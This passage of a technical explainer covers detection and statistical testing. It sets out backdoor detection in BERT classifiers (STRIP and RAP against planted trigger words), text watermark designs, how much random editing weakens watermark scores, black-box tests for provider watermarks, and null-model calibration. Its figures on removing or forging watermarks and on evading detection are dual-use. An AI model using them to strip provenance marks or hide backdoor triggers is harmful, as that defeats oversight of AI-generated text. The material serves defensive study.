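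The entropy formula can cause another false alarm because it measures how uncertain each prediction is without comparing predictions. If the classifier confidently labels one blend a 3 and the next a 5, the average entropy is close to zero even though the label has changed. A tester can guard against this by also counting how many blends get the same label. That count would not prevent a false alarm on an easy image, which may keep its correct label in every blend.

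The threshold limits how often such errors happen but cannot identify them. If 10 images in 10,000 have a trigger and STRIP catches them all, a 1% false positive rate still adds about 100 clean images to the 10 real cases. To separate an easy image from a triggered one, a tester needs a perturbation that affects them differently. If the trigger is small, the tester could cover small regions of the image one at a time. The prediction should change when the trigger is covered, whereas an easy image should usually keep its prediction because many other features support its label.

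### From images to text

Gao and colleagues suggested that STRIP could work on text if the tester replaced random words instead of blending images. They expected the trigger to usually escape replacement. Yang, Lin and colleagues (2021) tried this in *RAP* with classifiers built on BERT, an early language model from Google. The classifiers sorted three sets of reviews into positive and negative, and two sets of online comments into offensive and inoffensive.

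The backdoors were very strong. Two models trained on Amazon reviews classified even strings of random words containing the trigger as positive more than 99% of the time. STRIP still did badly on many datasets. With its threshold set for a 1% false positive rate, it missed between 1.12% and 87.89% of triggered texts, depending on the dataset and the attack.

Yang and colleagues attribute this to the perturbation, which was supposed to destroy only the rival but often destroyed the signal too. Their attacker inserted only one trigger word or sentence. If a tester replaces 40% of the words, a single trigger word disappears from about 40% of the copies, and the predictions on those copies become as uncertain as they would be for a clean text.

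Their alternative, RAP, adds a word and removes nothing. The defender chooses a label to protect, such as "positive", and a rare word to insert at the start of each text. The defender then adjusts the word's embedding, the list of numbers that represents it inside the model, and leaves the rest of the model unchanged. The aim is for the word to lower the probability of the protected label on clean texts by a moderate amount. If δ is the drop in probability on one text, training minimises the average of

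λ · max(0, c_low − δ) + max(0, δ − c_up),

where λ is a weight, normally 1. The first term penalises a drop smaller than c_low, for example 0.1, and the second penalises a drop larger than c_up. The upper limit is there because a very disruptive word might also change the predictions on triggered texts.

When the model gives a new text the protected label, the defender inserts the word and runs the model again. The label's probability should drop somewhat if the text is clean and hardly change if it contains the trigger. RAP flags the text if the drop is smaller than it was for 99% of known clean texts. RAP needs two predictions per text, whereas STRIP needs one for the original and one for each altered copy.

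RAP missed at most 1.35% of triggered texts in 14 of the 15 combinations of dataset and attack, and 9.67% in the other. It did better than STRIP in all 15 at similar false positive rates. The model's output on an unusually positive clean review might still change little when the word is inserted, just as its output on an easy photograph changes little under blending. But RAP trains its perturbation specifically to change the output on clean texts, so this alternative explanation is less plausible than it is with random replacement.

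### Strength checks and placebos

STRIP's failure on text shows why testers should check a perturbation's strength on known cases before they interpret a stable reading. In a survival test, the perturbation has to change the reading on cases without the signal and preserve it on cases with the signal. A tester who lacks real examples of the signal can make some by training a backdoor into a copy of the model or generating text with a known watermark.

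For STRIP, the average entropy on clean images provides part of this check. It was about 0.2 for blended digits and about 1 for blended photographs, although both datasets have ten classes. Blending therefore left the digit classifier much less uncertain than the photograph classifier, with a smaller entropy gap between clean and triggered images. RAP includes the check in training, by requiring the word to produce a minimum drop on clean texts.

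The average effect of an edit can hide the cases that matter most. In the watermark example, light edits might lower the scores of most ordinary texts but leave 9 of the 10 false positives flagged. The tester should therefore look separately at cases where the rival explanation is known to be true, such as unmarked texts with a lot of repeated formatting. If these texts are still flagged after the edit, the edit is too weak to rule out that explanation.

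A placebo perturbation changes the input but leaves both the signal and the rivals intact, to show whether the readout reacts to editing itself. Suppose a tester deletes a suspected trigger word and the model's unusual behaviour stops in 60 of 100 prompts. If deleting an unrelated word of similar length stops it in 58, the result is very little evidence about the suspected trigger. If the unrelated deletion stops it in only 3, the particular word clearly matters.

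For RAP, the placebo could be the same rare word, inserted in the same place but with its original embedding. If that also lowered the probability on clean texts, some of the drop would come from the extra word at the start and not from the trained embedding. For a direction in the activations, the tester could remove randomly chosen directions as the placebo. Removing them should change the activations by about as much as removing the suspected direction does, because a much smaller change might not affect the readout simply because it is small.

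A stable reading under a placebo suggests that the readout is not fragile, but it does not support the signal over rival explanations, because they all predict the same stability. The five swaps in the insect passage were in effect a placebo.

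## Detecting a text watermark with its key

Whoever holds a watermark's key can calculate how unmarked text should score, so watermark detection is a good test of the argument from invariance. Once a tester has scored the original text token by token, the watermark's survival under editing adds no evidence, which contradicts the editor of the insect passage.

### Three watermark designs

In all the main designs, software computes a seed from the secret key and the last few tokens, known as the context. It uses the seed to give every token in the vocabulary a random-looking value. The designs differ in how these values affect the choice of token.

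In the green-list design from *A Watermark for Large Language Models*, the software uses the seed to split the vocabulary at random into a green list and a red list. It adds a constant δ to the logit of every green token (a logit is the raw score a model gives a token before converting scores to probabilities). This multiplies the odds of a green token against a red one by e^δ, or about 7.4 when δ = 2. If "overcast" and "grey" each have a 50% probability and only "overcast" is green, its probability rises to 88%. But a red token that started at 99.9% stays at about 99.3% or higher, so the watermark has little effect where the context almost determines the next word.

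Green lists change the model's probabilities. Gumbel-max sampling, which the computer scientist Scott Aaronson proposed in 2022, leaves them unchanged on average over keys. As *TextSeal* describes it, the seed gives each token v a number R_v between 0 and 1, and the software picks the token with the highest value of

R_v^(1/p_v),

where p_v is the model's probability for that token. Suppose "overcast" has a probability of 0.6 and a number of 0.5, while "grey" has 0.4 and 0.7. The values are 0.5^(1/0.6) = 0.32 and 0.7^(1/0.4) = 0.41, so the model writes "grey". Over many random seeds, "overcast" would still win exactly 60% of the time.

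To detect this watermark, the software recomputes R for each token in the text and adds up −ln(1 − R). Each term averages 1 in unmarked text. In watermarked text, it averages 1.5 for a token that had a probability of 1/2, about 2.1 for a probability of 1/4, and 1 for a token that was certain. A watermarked text made of 200 choices between two equally likely words should total about 300, while unmarked text of that length averages 200 with a standard deviation of 14. With Gumbel-max, the same prompt and key always produce the same output. TextSeal reduces this problem by switching at random between two keys.

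SynthID-Text, the approach that Google and Anthropic use, chooses each token by a tournament:

1. Draw 2^m candidates from the model's probabilities, where m is the number of rounds. The same token can appear many times.
2. Pair up the candidates. The seed gives every token a score of 0 or 1 for this round, and the candidate with the higher score wins its pair. Ties are random.
3. Repeat with the winners and a fresh set of scores until one token is left.

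One setting in *How Good is Post-Hoc Watermarking With Language Model Rephrasing?* (2025) uses 30 rounds, which would require over a billion candidates in the first step. In practice, software can directly calculate each token's chance of winning.

Suppose the tournament has one round, and "overcast" and "grey" are equally likely. If "overcast" scores 1 and "grey" scores 0, "overcast" wins unless both candidates are "grey", so its probability is 75%. That probability falls to 25% if the scores are reversed and is 50% if they are equal. Averaged over all keys, it is 50%, the same as without the watermark. *Tracing Provenance and Detecting Tampering with Complementary LLM Watermarks* (2026) restates the theorem that the two match for any probabilities and any number of rounds.

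The simplest detector averages the tokens' scores over all rounds. Unmarked text averages 0.5. In the example, the watermarked choice averages 0.625 in the first round. A second round would average about 0.609, because the first round often makes one of the words more likely and leaves less choice. Each later round carries less evidence, so some detectors give later rounds less weight. The detector in *Every Bit, Everywhere, All at Once* (2026) uses weights that fall from 10 in the first round to 1 in the last.

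OpenAI's watermark, textGrain, also depends on a key and the preceding tokens (Dao, Wu and colleagues, 2026, *Are AI Watermarks Valid?*).

### Scoring a text

Green lists have the easiest score to work through by hand. If G of T tokens are green and chance alone would make a share g of them green, the z-score is

z = (G − gT) / √(Tg(1 − g)).

The numerator is the excess of green tokens over the expected number, and the denominator is the standard deviation of the green-token count in unmarked text. For a text of 200 tokens with g = 1/2 and 130 green tokens, the excess is 30 and the standard deviation is √50 ≈ 7.07, so z = 4.24. A common rule is to flag a text when z is above 4, which should happen to about 1 in 30,000 unmarked texts.

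The usual conversion from z to a p-value assumes a normal distribution and gives 1 in 90,000 for this text. An exact binomial calculation gives 1 in 75,000. *Watermarking Diffusion Language Models* (2025) warns that the normal approximation leads to more false positives than expected. The binomial calculation is fully valid only if the software draws each token's colour independently, but the original design fixes the size of the green list.

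A score of 4.24 is low for a watermarked text of this length. *A Watermark for Large Language Models* reports an experiment with δ = 2 in which a small model continued news articles. Its 200-token outputs averaged 159.5 green tokens, which gives a z-score of 8.4, and the detector flagged 98.4% of them. Most of the misses were texts where the model had few likely choices for the next token, such as passages it had memorised.

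### How editing weakens the score

Suppose somebody without the key replaces 20% of the tokens at random. In this design, a token's colour depends on the token itself and the one before it, so its score survives only if both stay in place. That happens with probability 0.8 × 0.8 = 64%. The other 36% of the scores come from new pairs of tokens, and about half of those are green by chance. The expected excess therefore falls from 30 to 19.2, and z falls to about 2.7, which is too low for the text to be flagged.

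Replacing a share r of the tokens multiplies the expected z-score by (1 − r)^(h + 1), where h is the number of context tokens. With a four-token context, which Dao and colleagues attribute to SynthID-Text and textGrain, a 20% replacement would leave only 33% of the scores intact and lower a z-score of 4.24 to 1.4. Short contexts make a watermark harder to remove, but they repeat more often within a text. Watermarks in longer texts also withstand more replacement. If 65% of the tokens are green before replacement, z is 0.3√T for a text of T tokens, so with a one-token context, a text of about 435 tokens or more still scores above 4 after a 20% replacement.

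In *ClockMark*, Qiu, Fang and Chang (2026) measured this decay for their watermark, which has a one-token context. They edited 200-token texts in the style of news articles and ran a detector with a false positive rate of 1%.

| Share of tokens edited | Detected after deletion | Detected after replacement |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99.8% | 99.8% |
| 10% | 99.3% | 96.9% |
| 30% | 96.2% | 69.8% |
| 50% | 59.6% | 13.8% |

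Deletion does less damage than replacement partly because it also shortens the text. If an editor deletes or replaces half the tokens in a 200-token text, about 50 of the original pairs survive either way, but they make up about half of all pairs after deletion and only a quarter after replacement. Detection also depends on the type of text. When the model was answering questions instead of continuing news articles, Qiu and colleagues detected only 14.4% of the texts after a 30% replacement.

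### Why surviving an edit adds no evidence

An unmarked text can have 130 green tokens out of 200 by luck. The same random edit leaves about 128 of its scores unchanged, of which about 83 are green, and creates 72 new pairs, of which about 36 are green. The total is then about 119, and z falls to about 2.7, just as it fell for the watermarked text.

Replacing a fifth of the tokens is like tossing 72 of 200 coins again and leaving the other 128 as they fell, so part of a lucky excess of heads should remain. Somebody who got 130 heads and then tossed all 200 coins again should expect about 100.

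The general proof is short. Let X be the original text, K the key and Y the edited text. The editor works from X without the key, and knows nothing else about whether X is watermarked. The probability of any particular edit then depends only on X:

P(Y | X, K, watermarked) = P(Y | X, K, unmarked) = P(Y | X).

The likelihood ratio for everything the tester has seen is

P(X, K | watermarked) · P(Y | X) / [P(X, K | unmarked) · P(Y | X)].

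The factor P(Y | X) cancels, leaving the likelihood ratio of the original text and key. The detector computes its new score from Y and K alone, so that score cannot add evidence either. The proof holds for any watermark design, any detector and any number of edited copies.

The mistake can be large. Suppose a watermark gives each token a 65% chance of being green, independently of the others. The original text, with 130 green tokens, then has a likelihood ratio of about 9,300, and the edited copy on its own has a ratio of about 40. A tester who treats the two readings as independent multiplies them and gets about 380,000, but the correct ratio for both together is still about 9,300.

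In a new passage from the same source, however, every pair gets a fresh score. If another 200 tokens include 130 green ones, the two ratios multiply to about 87 million. If the source were unmarked, the green count would most likely have fallen back to about 100.

Edits can still inform a tester who doesn't have all the scores. In the earlier example of 1,000 watermarked and 1,000 ordinary texts, the tester knew only that the first reading was a flag. A second flag after light editing added a little evidence because it suggested that the original score had been well above the threshold. Removing repeated formatting added much more evidence for a similar reason. A tester with the token scores could have got the same information from the original text by counting each repeated pair once.

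The same is true of a tester who knows only the total. Green tokens are better evidence of a watermark where the model had several good choices, so an edit that mostly affected those places could separate a watermarked text from one with many green tokens by chance. But a detector can use that difference without editing the text. TextSeal's detector, for example, gives more weight to tokens that are hard for a small auxiliary model to predict.

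The proof assumes that the editor doesn't have the key. In a 1,000-token text whose tokens are all green, an editor with the key could replace 200 tokens and turn as many as 400 red, lowering z to 6.3. Without the key, replacing 200 tokens would turn about 200 red and leave z at about 19. An editor with the key could also forge a watermark by adding green tokens.

### Changing the key

A more useful perturbation is to change the key again, this time using many keys drawn at random. If the text with 130 green tokens has a watermark, it should have about 100 green tokens under any other key. If the score is high because of how the detector handles the text, other keys should often produce high scores too.

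Repetition can make high z-scores much more common than the formula predicts, which is what went wrong with the insect passage. Suppose a text of 200 scored tokens contains 150 different pairs once each and one further pair 50 times. If a key makes the repeated pair green, all 50 copies count as green. About one key in seven gives this text a z-score above 4, while the formula predicts about 1 in 30,000.

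Counting each distinct pair only once corrects the formula. For a fixed text and a random key, the colours of N distinct pairs are then like N coin tosses, assuming the software draws them independently. The tester doesn't need to know how people write, because all the randomness comes from the key. In *FissionGuard*, Wei, Bao and colleagues (2026) state the general condition that each token's score must have the same known distribution, whichever token it is. The scores of unmarked text then have a known distribution, because the text was written without the key.

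Qiu and colleagues derive an exact null distribution in this way for ClockMark, which hides a message of b bits. The key gives every distinct pair of neighbouring tokens a list of b random numbers from a standard normal distribution. The detector adds up the lists over all N pairs to get S₁, …, S_b, and calculates

E = (S₁² + … + S_b²) / N.

In an unmarked text, each S_j is a sum of N independent standard normal numbers, so S_j/√N is also standard normal. E is then a sum of b squared standard normals, so it has a chi-square distribution with b degrees of freedom, whatever the length of the text. For a 32-bit message, E averages 32 in unmarked text and exceeds 53.5 only 1% of the time. Counting a repeated pair more than once would make this calculation wrong, because the copies have identical lists and so aren't independent.

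A tester who has no such formula can rank the real key among M random ones:

p = (1 + number of other keys that score at least as high) / (M + 1).

If the text is unmarked, it is independent of the real key, so that key is as likely as any random key to take any place in the ranking. *Robust Distortion-free Watermarks for Language Models* (2023) uses this argument to show that the p-value is valid without approximation. The argument holds for any scoring rule, including one that counts repeated pairs many times. In the example with the repeated pair, about a seventh of the other keys would also give a z-score above 4, so a real score just above 4 would have a p-value of about 0.14.

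The smallest possible p-value is 1/(M + 1), which is 0.001 with 999 other keys. The text with 130 green tokens would almost certainly get this value, since the chance that any of the 999 keys gives as high a score is about 1%. To show by ranking alone that its score is a 1-in-75,000 event, the tester would need about 75,000 keys. This is feasible for green lists because scoring a text does not require running the language model. The tester has to name the real key in advance, since searching through many keys for a high score would require a correction for the number of keys tried.

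An unmarked text that scores high by chance loses its high score under other keys, just as a watermarked text does, so changing the key does not rule out chance. The p-value measures how rare such a chance score would be. Scoring with other keys also cannot reveal a bias in the real key. As Dao and colleagues explain, a key may happen to put many common word pairs on its green lists, which raises the scores of ordinary text. Changing the key removes that bias along with any watermark signal. The exact null distribution is an average over all keys, but a provider marks and checks every text with one key, so the tester also needs to score known unmarked texts with the real key to measure its false positive rate.

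The table compares four checks on a high green-list score. "Near chance" means that about half the tokens are green.

| Reason for the high score | Replace 20% of tokens at random | Same text, other keys | New text from the same source, real key | Unmarked text from other sources, real key |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Watermark | Excess falls to about 64% | Near chance | High again | Near chance |
| Luck | Excess falls to about 64% | Near chance | Near chance | Near chance |
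| Repeated pairs | Excess falls to about 64% | High for many keys | High if the same pairs recur | Usually near chance |
| Key that favours common pairs | Excess falls to about 64% | Near chance | Somewhat high | Somewhat high |

Random editing is the only check that gives the same result in every row.

### Claude's watermark and the EU rule

Anthropic announced in August 2026 that new Claude models would watermark their text with a version of SynthID-Text. It has not disclosed the context length or the rules for repeated contexts, as Desyatirikov (2026) notes in *Watermark Claims Under Test*. A detector with Anthropic's key estimates the probability that Claude wrote at least part of a text. It cannot recognise text from other companies' models, which have different keys, and it cannot show that a person wrote a text.

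Anthropic's account of what the watermark can and cannot mark follows from the way it works:

- **Length.** Detection is unreliable on short passages and improves as the text gets longer, because each choice of word adds a little evidence.
- **Factual text.** After "Isaac Newton's most famous work was called Principia", only "Mathematica" is correct, so there is no choice for the watermark to influence.
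- **Code.** Code generally carries less of the watermark than prose because much of it has to be exact. Comments leave more freedom.
- **Editing by Claude.** If Claude only corrects a person's grammar, the watermark can exist only in the corrections, which may be too few to detect. A translation by Claude carries the watermark throughout.
- **Editing by others.** A complete rewrite that replaces every word removes the watermark.

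The watermark exists because Article 50(2) of the EU's AI Act requires providers to make AI-generated text, images, audio and video detectable by machine. *Provenance, Not Proof*, a blog post from the United Nations University (UNU), quotes the Act as requiring the marking to be reliable "as far as this is technically feasible". In July 2026 Anthropic signed a code of practice on how to comply, which about 190 organisations have signed in total. According to UNU, the code exempts texts of under 200 tokens. A minimum length is sensible because shorter texts give weaker evidence. In the green-list example, with 65% of tokens green, z is 4.2 at 200 tokens but only 3 at 100.

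The duty has applied since 2 August 2026, with a transition period for older models. Anthropic now lists watermarks for models as old as Claude Opus 3, though six of the older models may not mark their text reliably if a user changes their sampling settings. Anthropic applies the watermark worldwide because it does not yet have a lasting way to limit it by region.

People who publish AI-generated text have a separate duty under the Act. According to *Anthropic Is Now Watermarking Claude's Text*, a note by the law firm Barnes & Thornburg, they generally have to disclose that the text is AI-generated only if it informs the public about certain matters of public interest. The duty doesn't apply if a person has genuinely reviewed the text and somebody takes legal responsibility for publishing it.

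In August, Anthropic said a detection service would follow soon. The service is now in private preview for regulators, law enforcement, the media, fact-checkers, independent researchers, educational organisations, EU civil society groups and some companies that have to check their own output. Most people still cannot test a text for the watermark, as Stellman (2026) points out in *Claude Watermarks Your Words, and You Can't Check Them (Yet)*.

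Someone with access to a detector but not its key can also run fewer tests. A teacher whose school joined the preview could edit a suspect essay and resubmit it, but could not score it with 999 other keys. The teacher would do better to submit essays known to be written by hand by students, on the same subject and in the same format, and see whether the detector flags any.

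## Detecting a watermark without its key, by varying the prompt

Someone without the key or access to a detector can still send a model prompts and read its replies. This may be enough to find out whether the model watermarks its text, but not to check a single suspect essay. *Black-Box Detection of Language Model Watermarks* (Gloaguen, Jovanović and colleagues, 2024) presents a statistical test for each of three families of watermark. Each test looks across many replies for a regularity that the watermark would leave and that an unmarked model should not show.

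### The red-green test

The red-green family consists of green lists and related watermarks, in which only the last few tokens determine which words get a boost. The test asks the model to complete a short sentence, such as "I bought 3333", with a random word from a list of four fruits. The tester varies the opening ("I bought", "I ate" and so on) and the digit separately, and keeps the rest of the prompt the same. The model copies the sentence before adding a fruit, so the digits come right before the fruit. A long enough run of digits fills the watermark's whole context.

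With ten openings and nine digits, there are 90 sentences:

1. Find the fruit that the model picks most often, say plums.
2. Send each sentence 100 times and convert the share p of replies with plums into log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)).
3. Put the results in a grid with a row for each opening and a column for each digit, and subtract each row's median.
4. Estimate the noise σ as the square root of the median row variance. Flag a cell red if it is more than 1.96σ below zero and green if it is more than 1.96σ above.
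5. For each column, count the red flags and the green flags and keep the larger count. The statistic S is the largest column count minus the smallest.

To get a p-value, the tester shuffles the 90 values among the cells 10,000 times and recalculates S each time. The p-value is the upper limit of a 99% confidence interval for the share of shuffles with an S at least as high as the real one.

Suppose plums get a red flag after 3333 with all ten openings, and no other cell gets a flag. Then S is 10. If ten flags fell on the grid at random, they would all land in one column about once in 640 billion tries.

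### Why the columns point to a key

A model's ordinary preferences depend mostly on what a sentence means. It may choose plums often in general, or especially after "I harvested", but subtracting the row medians removes both effects. If its choices are erratic, the flags scatter over the grid and shuffling makes little difference. There is no obvious reason for it to favour plums after 2222 and avoid them after 3333, both when somebody bought the fruit and when somebody ate it.

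A keyed rule produces this pattern. The software computes the seed from the digits alone, so the green list changes with the digit but not with the verb. In Gloaguen and colleagues' simplified model, plums become less likely if they are red and at least one other fruit is green, more likely if they are the only green fruit, and otherwise stay equally likely. If half the vocabulary is green, the probabilities of these three outcomes are 7/16, 1/16 and 1/2. All nine digits give the same outcome for only about one key in 400, so some columns nearly always differ from the others.

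The preference therefore has to persist when the opening changes and shift when the digit changes. If it persisted through both changes, it would be an ordinary tendency to choose plums, and S would be near zero.

The main alternative to a watermark is a language habit that also depends on the last few words. Such habits are common. For example, "a bunch of" makes "bananas" more likely than "plums" in any sentence. Digits are a sensible choice because they don't suggest any particular fruit, but the shuffling cannot test this. If an unmarked model favoured plums after a 2, it would produce the same columns as a watermark.

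Gloaguen and colleagues also assume that the noise is symmetric, that the sampled shares match the model's true probabilities, and that the green list is not the same after every digit. They offer no theoretical guarantee that the test will find a watermark.

### Counting replies and clearing the cache

*Robust Distortion-free Watermarks for Language Models* describes a fixed-sampling watermark, whose key is a list of random numbers. For each reply, the software picks a random starting point in the list and uses the numbers in sequence from there to choose the tokens. The same prompt and starting point always give the same reply, so a key with 256 entries allows at most 256 different replies to any prompt.

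To test for this, Gloaguen and colleagues kept the prompt fixed. They sent "This is the story of" 1,000 times and counted the distinct replies of 50 tokens. For a key with K entries, the expected number after n queries is

K(1 − (1 − 1/K)ⁿ).

This gives about 251 distinct replies for a key with 256 entries and 791 for one with 2,048, while an unmarked model should give 1,000. A Mann-Whitney test, which compares two sets of numbers by rank, then checks the running count of distinct replies against a straight line. The test assumes independent observations, but each point in a running count includes the earlier ones, so p-values as small as 10⁻¹⁰⁵ should not be taken literally. The main rival explanation for a low count is that the model's replies vary little even without a watermark. Claude 3's replies did vary little, so the researchers used replies of 75 tokens for it.

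Cache-augmented watermarks keep a record of the contexts they have already marked and skip the watermark when one recurs. The tester asks the model to write a long random string and then pick one of two fruits. Repeating the request straight away shows the model's ordinary preference, because the string is now in the cache. Repeating it after the cache has cleared shows the preference under the watermark. In one scheme, DiPmark, a typical setting moves a 50% preference to either 20% or 80%. Fisher's exact test gives the probability of a difference this large between the two sets of replies if both came from the same preference. The prompt stays the same throughout, but the tester has to know or guess when the cache clears.

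### Error rates, costs and the first commercial tests

Gloaguen and colleagues ran the tests on seven open models, with and without watermarks. The table uses a 5% significance threshold and OpenAI's November 2024 prices for GPT-4o.

| Test | Detection of its own watermark family | Highest false positive rate on an unmarked model | Queries | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red-green | Median p-value below 0.05 in 54 of 56 combinations of model and setting | 5% | 8,100 | $2.43 |
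| Fixed-sampling | 100% on all seven models | 10% | 1,000 | $0.28 |
| Cache-augmented | 56% to 100% | 10% | 150 | $0.10 |

The cost estimate for the red-green test assumes a nine-by-nine grid, but the full ten-by-nine grid takes 9,000 queries. The test's two failures were both on Qwen2-7B. The published detection rates for another model, Yi1.5-9B, are inconsistent because three settings have a rate of 0% at the 5% threshold but 100% at the stricter 1% threshold, so the median p-values are safer to use. The fixed-sampling test also flagged Yi1.5-9B in 30% of runs when the model's output had a DiPmark watermark, which belongs to a different family.

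In 2024 the same researchers ran all three tests on GPT-4, Claude 3 and Gemini 1.0 Pro. The lowest of the nine p-values was 0.135, so they found no evidence of a watermark. None of the three providers had said that these services were watermarked.

Google then released SynthID-Text, and the red-green test easily detected it on a local copy of Google's open model Gemma-7B. SynthID-Text skips contexts it has already marked, so the length of the digit run is critical. If the context is four tokens and each digit is one token, a run of five identical digits makes the same context appear twice in the reply, and SynthID-Text leaves the fruit unmarked.

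Jovanović, Gloaguen and Vechev (2024), in *Probing Google DeepMind's SynthID-Text Watermark*, found no reliable evidence of a watermark in replies from the Gemini 1.5 API, which is consistent with Google's statement that only the Gemini app and website had one. They did not test the app or website because neither is suited to thousands of similar prompts. Their test appears to be the latest public one of Gemini's text. Google opened a SynthID detector worldwide in October 2026, but Romero (2026), in *Google's SynthID AI content detector expands globally*, describes it as a detector for images and videos.

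### Testing Claude

Claude is a better test case because Anthropic lists which models it watermarks. In September 2026, Desyatirikov ran the red-green test on one of the listed models, Claude Fable 5.1, in ten configurations. The test found no watermark in any of them, although it had detected SynthID-Text on a small open model with similar numbers of samples.

One possible reason is that the model copies the digits from the prompt. If the software counts contexts in the prompt as already used, it skips the watermark at the word that the test measures. When Desyatirikov made this one change to the watermark on the open model, S fell from 9 to 1, the same as with no watermark, so more samples would not have helped.

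The obvious remedy, a prompt that makes the model write the digits without copying them, can produce a false positive. When the prompt described the number in words, as so many copies of a digit, the unmarked open model began to prefer certain fruits after certain digits. The test flagged this preference with a p-value of 0.0007, although the rival explanation was correct and there was no watermark.

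Desyatirikov's final design showed Claude a forty-digit number with spaces between the digits and asked it to remove the spaces. Nine versions of the number differed only in the last digit. Fable chose kiwis about 70% of the time after a final 1 or 2 and about 20% after a 3, 5 or 6. The p-value was 0.0005, with shuffling kept within each row so that differences between openings could not affect the result. Two Claude models that had no watermark at the time showed no such pattern.

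This was still not a clear detection. Fable refused 44% of the requests, and it refused more often for some digits than for others, which could have created a pattern. Desyatirikov had decided beforehand to treat such a result as inconclusive. In a later check, Qwen3-8B, an open model with no watermark, showed a shift as large as Fable's with the same kind of prompt.

By November, Anthropic also listed the two models that had served as controls. Desyatirikov sent them the same prompts again and also tested two newer models. In the table, the shift is the difference between the highest and lowest average share for the model's favourite fruit across final digits, after adjusting for the opening. The correlation compares how the share of kiwis varied with the final digit.

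| Model | Month (2026) | Listed as watermarked | Shift | Correlation with Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1 | September | Yes | 0.57 | – |
| Sonnet 5 | September | No | 0.12 | 0.53 |
| Sonnet 5 | November | Yes | 0.47 | 0.86 |
| Haiku 4.5 | September | No | 0.07 | −0.11 |
| Haiku 4.5 | November | Yes | 0.13 | 0.52 |
| Sonnet 5.5 | November | Yes | 0.48 | 0.78 |
| Haiku 5.5 | November | Yes | 0.39 | 0.89 |

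The change in Sonnet 5 is the best evidence of a watermark, because a natural preference for kiwis after a 2 should already have been there in September, unless Anthropic changed something else about the model in between. The models refused none of the November requests, so refusals cannot explain the pattern. Shared keys would explain the similarity between models, though related models might also share some natural preferences.

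However, Sonnet 5's p-value on the main statistic was 0.016, which missed the planned threshold of 0.01, and Haiku 4.5 hardly changed. Desyatirikov has no explanation for the Haiku result, but concludes that a watermark is the most plausible explanation for Fable's shift. Confirming this would require Anthropic's detector.

### Watermarks that outsiders should not be able to detect

Anthropic calls its watermark "undetectable to the reader", and an informal quiz supports the same claim about SynthID-Text. In *Readers can't identify watermarked AI text*, Goedecke showed people three answers to each question, one of them watermarked. But a pattern that no reader notices in one reply may be easy to detect across thousands of replies.

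Watermarks such as Gumbel-max, which leave the model's probabilities unchanged on average over all keys, can also be detected this way. If a provider uses only one key, an outsider can draw many replies with the same seed. Liu, Guan and colleagues (2024) did this in *Can Watermarked LLMs be Identified by Users via Crafted Prompts?* by asking models to write a meaningless string, such as "abcd", before naming a country with a large population. Changing the string changes the seed. If the model has a watermark, the change should shift the answers to two similar questions in similar ways. On a scale where 1 means identical shifts, the average similarity was 0.03 for unmarked models, 0.42 for green lists and 0.85 for Gumbel-max.

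A provider can make detection harder by changing keys at random. Liu and colleagues tried switching between a key and its inverse, which suppresses whatever the key boosts. The two cancelled out, and the similarity for green lists fell from 0.42 to 0.05. A second version of their test still found the watermark by having the model write three random words first and grouping the replies by those words, which tend to reveal which key was in use. Using eight keys weakened this test too, but also made the watermark easier to remove by rewriting the text.

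Cryptographers have a stricter standard, which Gunn, Zhao and Song, in *An Undetectable Watermark for Generative Image Models*, credit to earlier work by Christ, Gunn and Zamir on language models. Let A be any efficient procedure that sends a model as many queries as it has time for, choosing each in light of the earlier replies, and then returns a verdict. The watermark is undetectable if, for every such A,

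|P(A returns "watermarked" | watermarked model) − P(A returns "watermarked" | unmarked model)|

is negligible. For a statistical test, these two probabilities are its detection rate and its false positive rate. A test that flags 5% of unmarked models can then flag only about 5% of watermarked ones, so a flag has a likelihood ratio of about 1. This applies to all the tests above and to any efficient test that somebody might invent later.

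The scheme by Christ, Gunn and Zamir can escape the red-green test. As Gloaguen and colleagues describe it, the software writes without a watermark until the text contains enough randomness, then uses that text as a seed. The red-green test makes the model copy a fixed sentence, which contains almost no randomness, so the model's choice of fruit is unmarked. If the tester lets the model write freely, each reply produces a different random passage and therefore a different seed, so the tester never gets the second draw from the same seed that would reveal a bias.

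This protection has drawbacks. Gloaguen and colleagues considered the scheme not yet practical, mainly because it generated text slowly. They tried a simpler version, which applies Gumbel-max sampling only after sufficiently random contexts. Raising the required randomness weakened both their own test and the detector with the key, but it weakened their test faster. Gunn, Zhao and Song warn that their image experiments used settings outside the conditions of the proof, so their watermark is not suitable where undetectability is critical.

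If an outsider's test finds no watermark, that is evidence only against watermarks the test could have detected. If a provider used a truly undetectable watermark, only people with access to the key or a detector could find it.

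## Calibrating the test: how often pure chance looks invariant

Suppose a detector flags a text and then flags 18 of 20 edited copies. Whether 18 is a lot depends on how many copies the detector would flag if the text had no hidden signal. To find out, a tester can make the same 20 edits to texts known to have no signal and count how many copies of each text the detector flags. These counts give the null distribution for the number of flagged copies.

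The signal-free texts have to go through the same selection as the suspect text. Testers usually start editing a text because it was flagged, so they should compare it with signal-free texts that were also flagged. In the earlier example, 90% of the flagged signal-free texts kept their flag after a light edit. The share among all signal-free texts was only 0.9%, because few were flagged in the first place.

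Even a meaningless readout can be very stable. Suppose a probe multiplies the numbers in an activation by random weights, adds up the results and answers yes if the total is above average. If the totals before and after an edit follow a joint normal distribution with correlation ρ, the answer stays the same with probability

1 − arccos(ρ)/π.

If ρ is 0.95, which is plausible for a light edit, the random probe gives the same output before and after the edit for 90% of texts. A trained probe whose output stays the same for 90% of texts may therefore be no more stable than the random one.

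### Rerunning the method where there is nothing to find

In 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. Because a standard analysis of the time did not correct for the number of comparisons, it found places in the salmon's brain that seemed to predict the emotions in the photographs. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) describes similar results from AI research, in which a full analysis of a system known to lack the relevant mechanism still produces an explanation. In one demonstration, a probe sorted positive film reviews from negative ones better than chance, using activations from a BERT model whose weights were all random. The model had learned nothing, but different words still produce different activations, and a probe can learn which activations go with negative reviews.

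The paper's remedy is to repeat the whole method on randomised systems:

1. Choose a number T that measures the finding, such as the probe's accuracy. For a claim about invariance, T can be the share of edited texts for which the probe's answer stays the same.
2. Make a set of randomised versions of the system that lack whatever the finding is supposed to be about.
3. Repeat every step of the method on each version, including training a new probe, and calculate T again.
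4. Rank the real T among the randomised ones to get a p-value, as with watermark keys.

Twenty randomised versions are enough for a p-value just below 0.05.

There are several ways to randomise, and each answers a different question.

| Randomisation | What it keeps | What it removes | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shuffle the labels | The model and its activations | The link between each text and its label | Could a probe do this well by fitting noise? |
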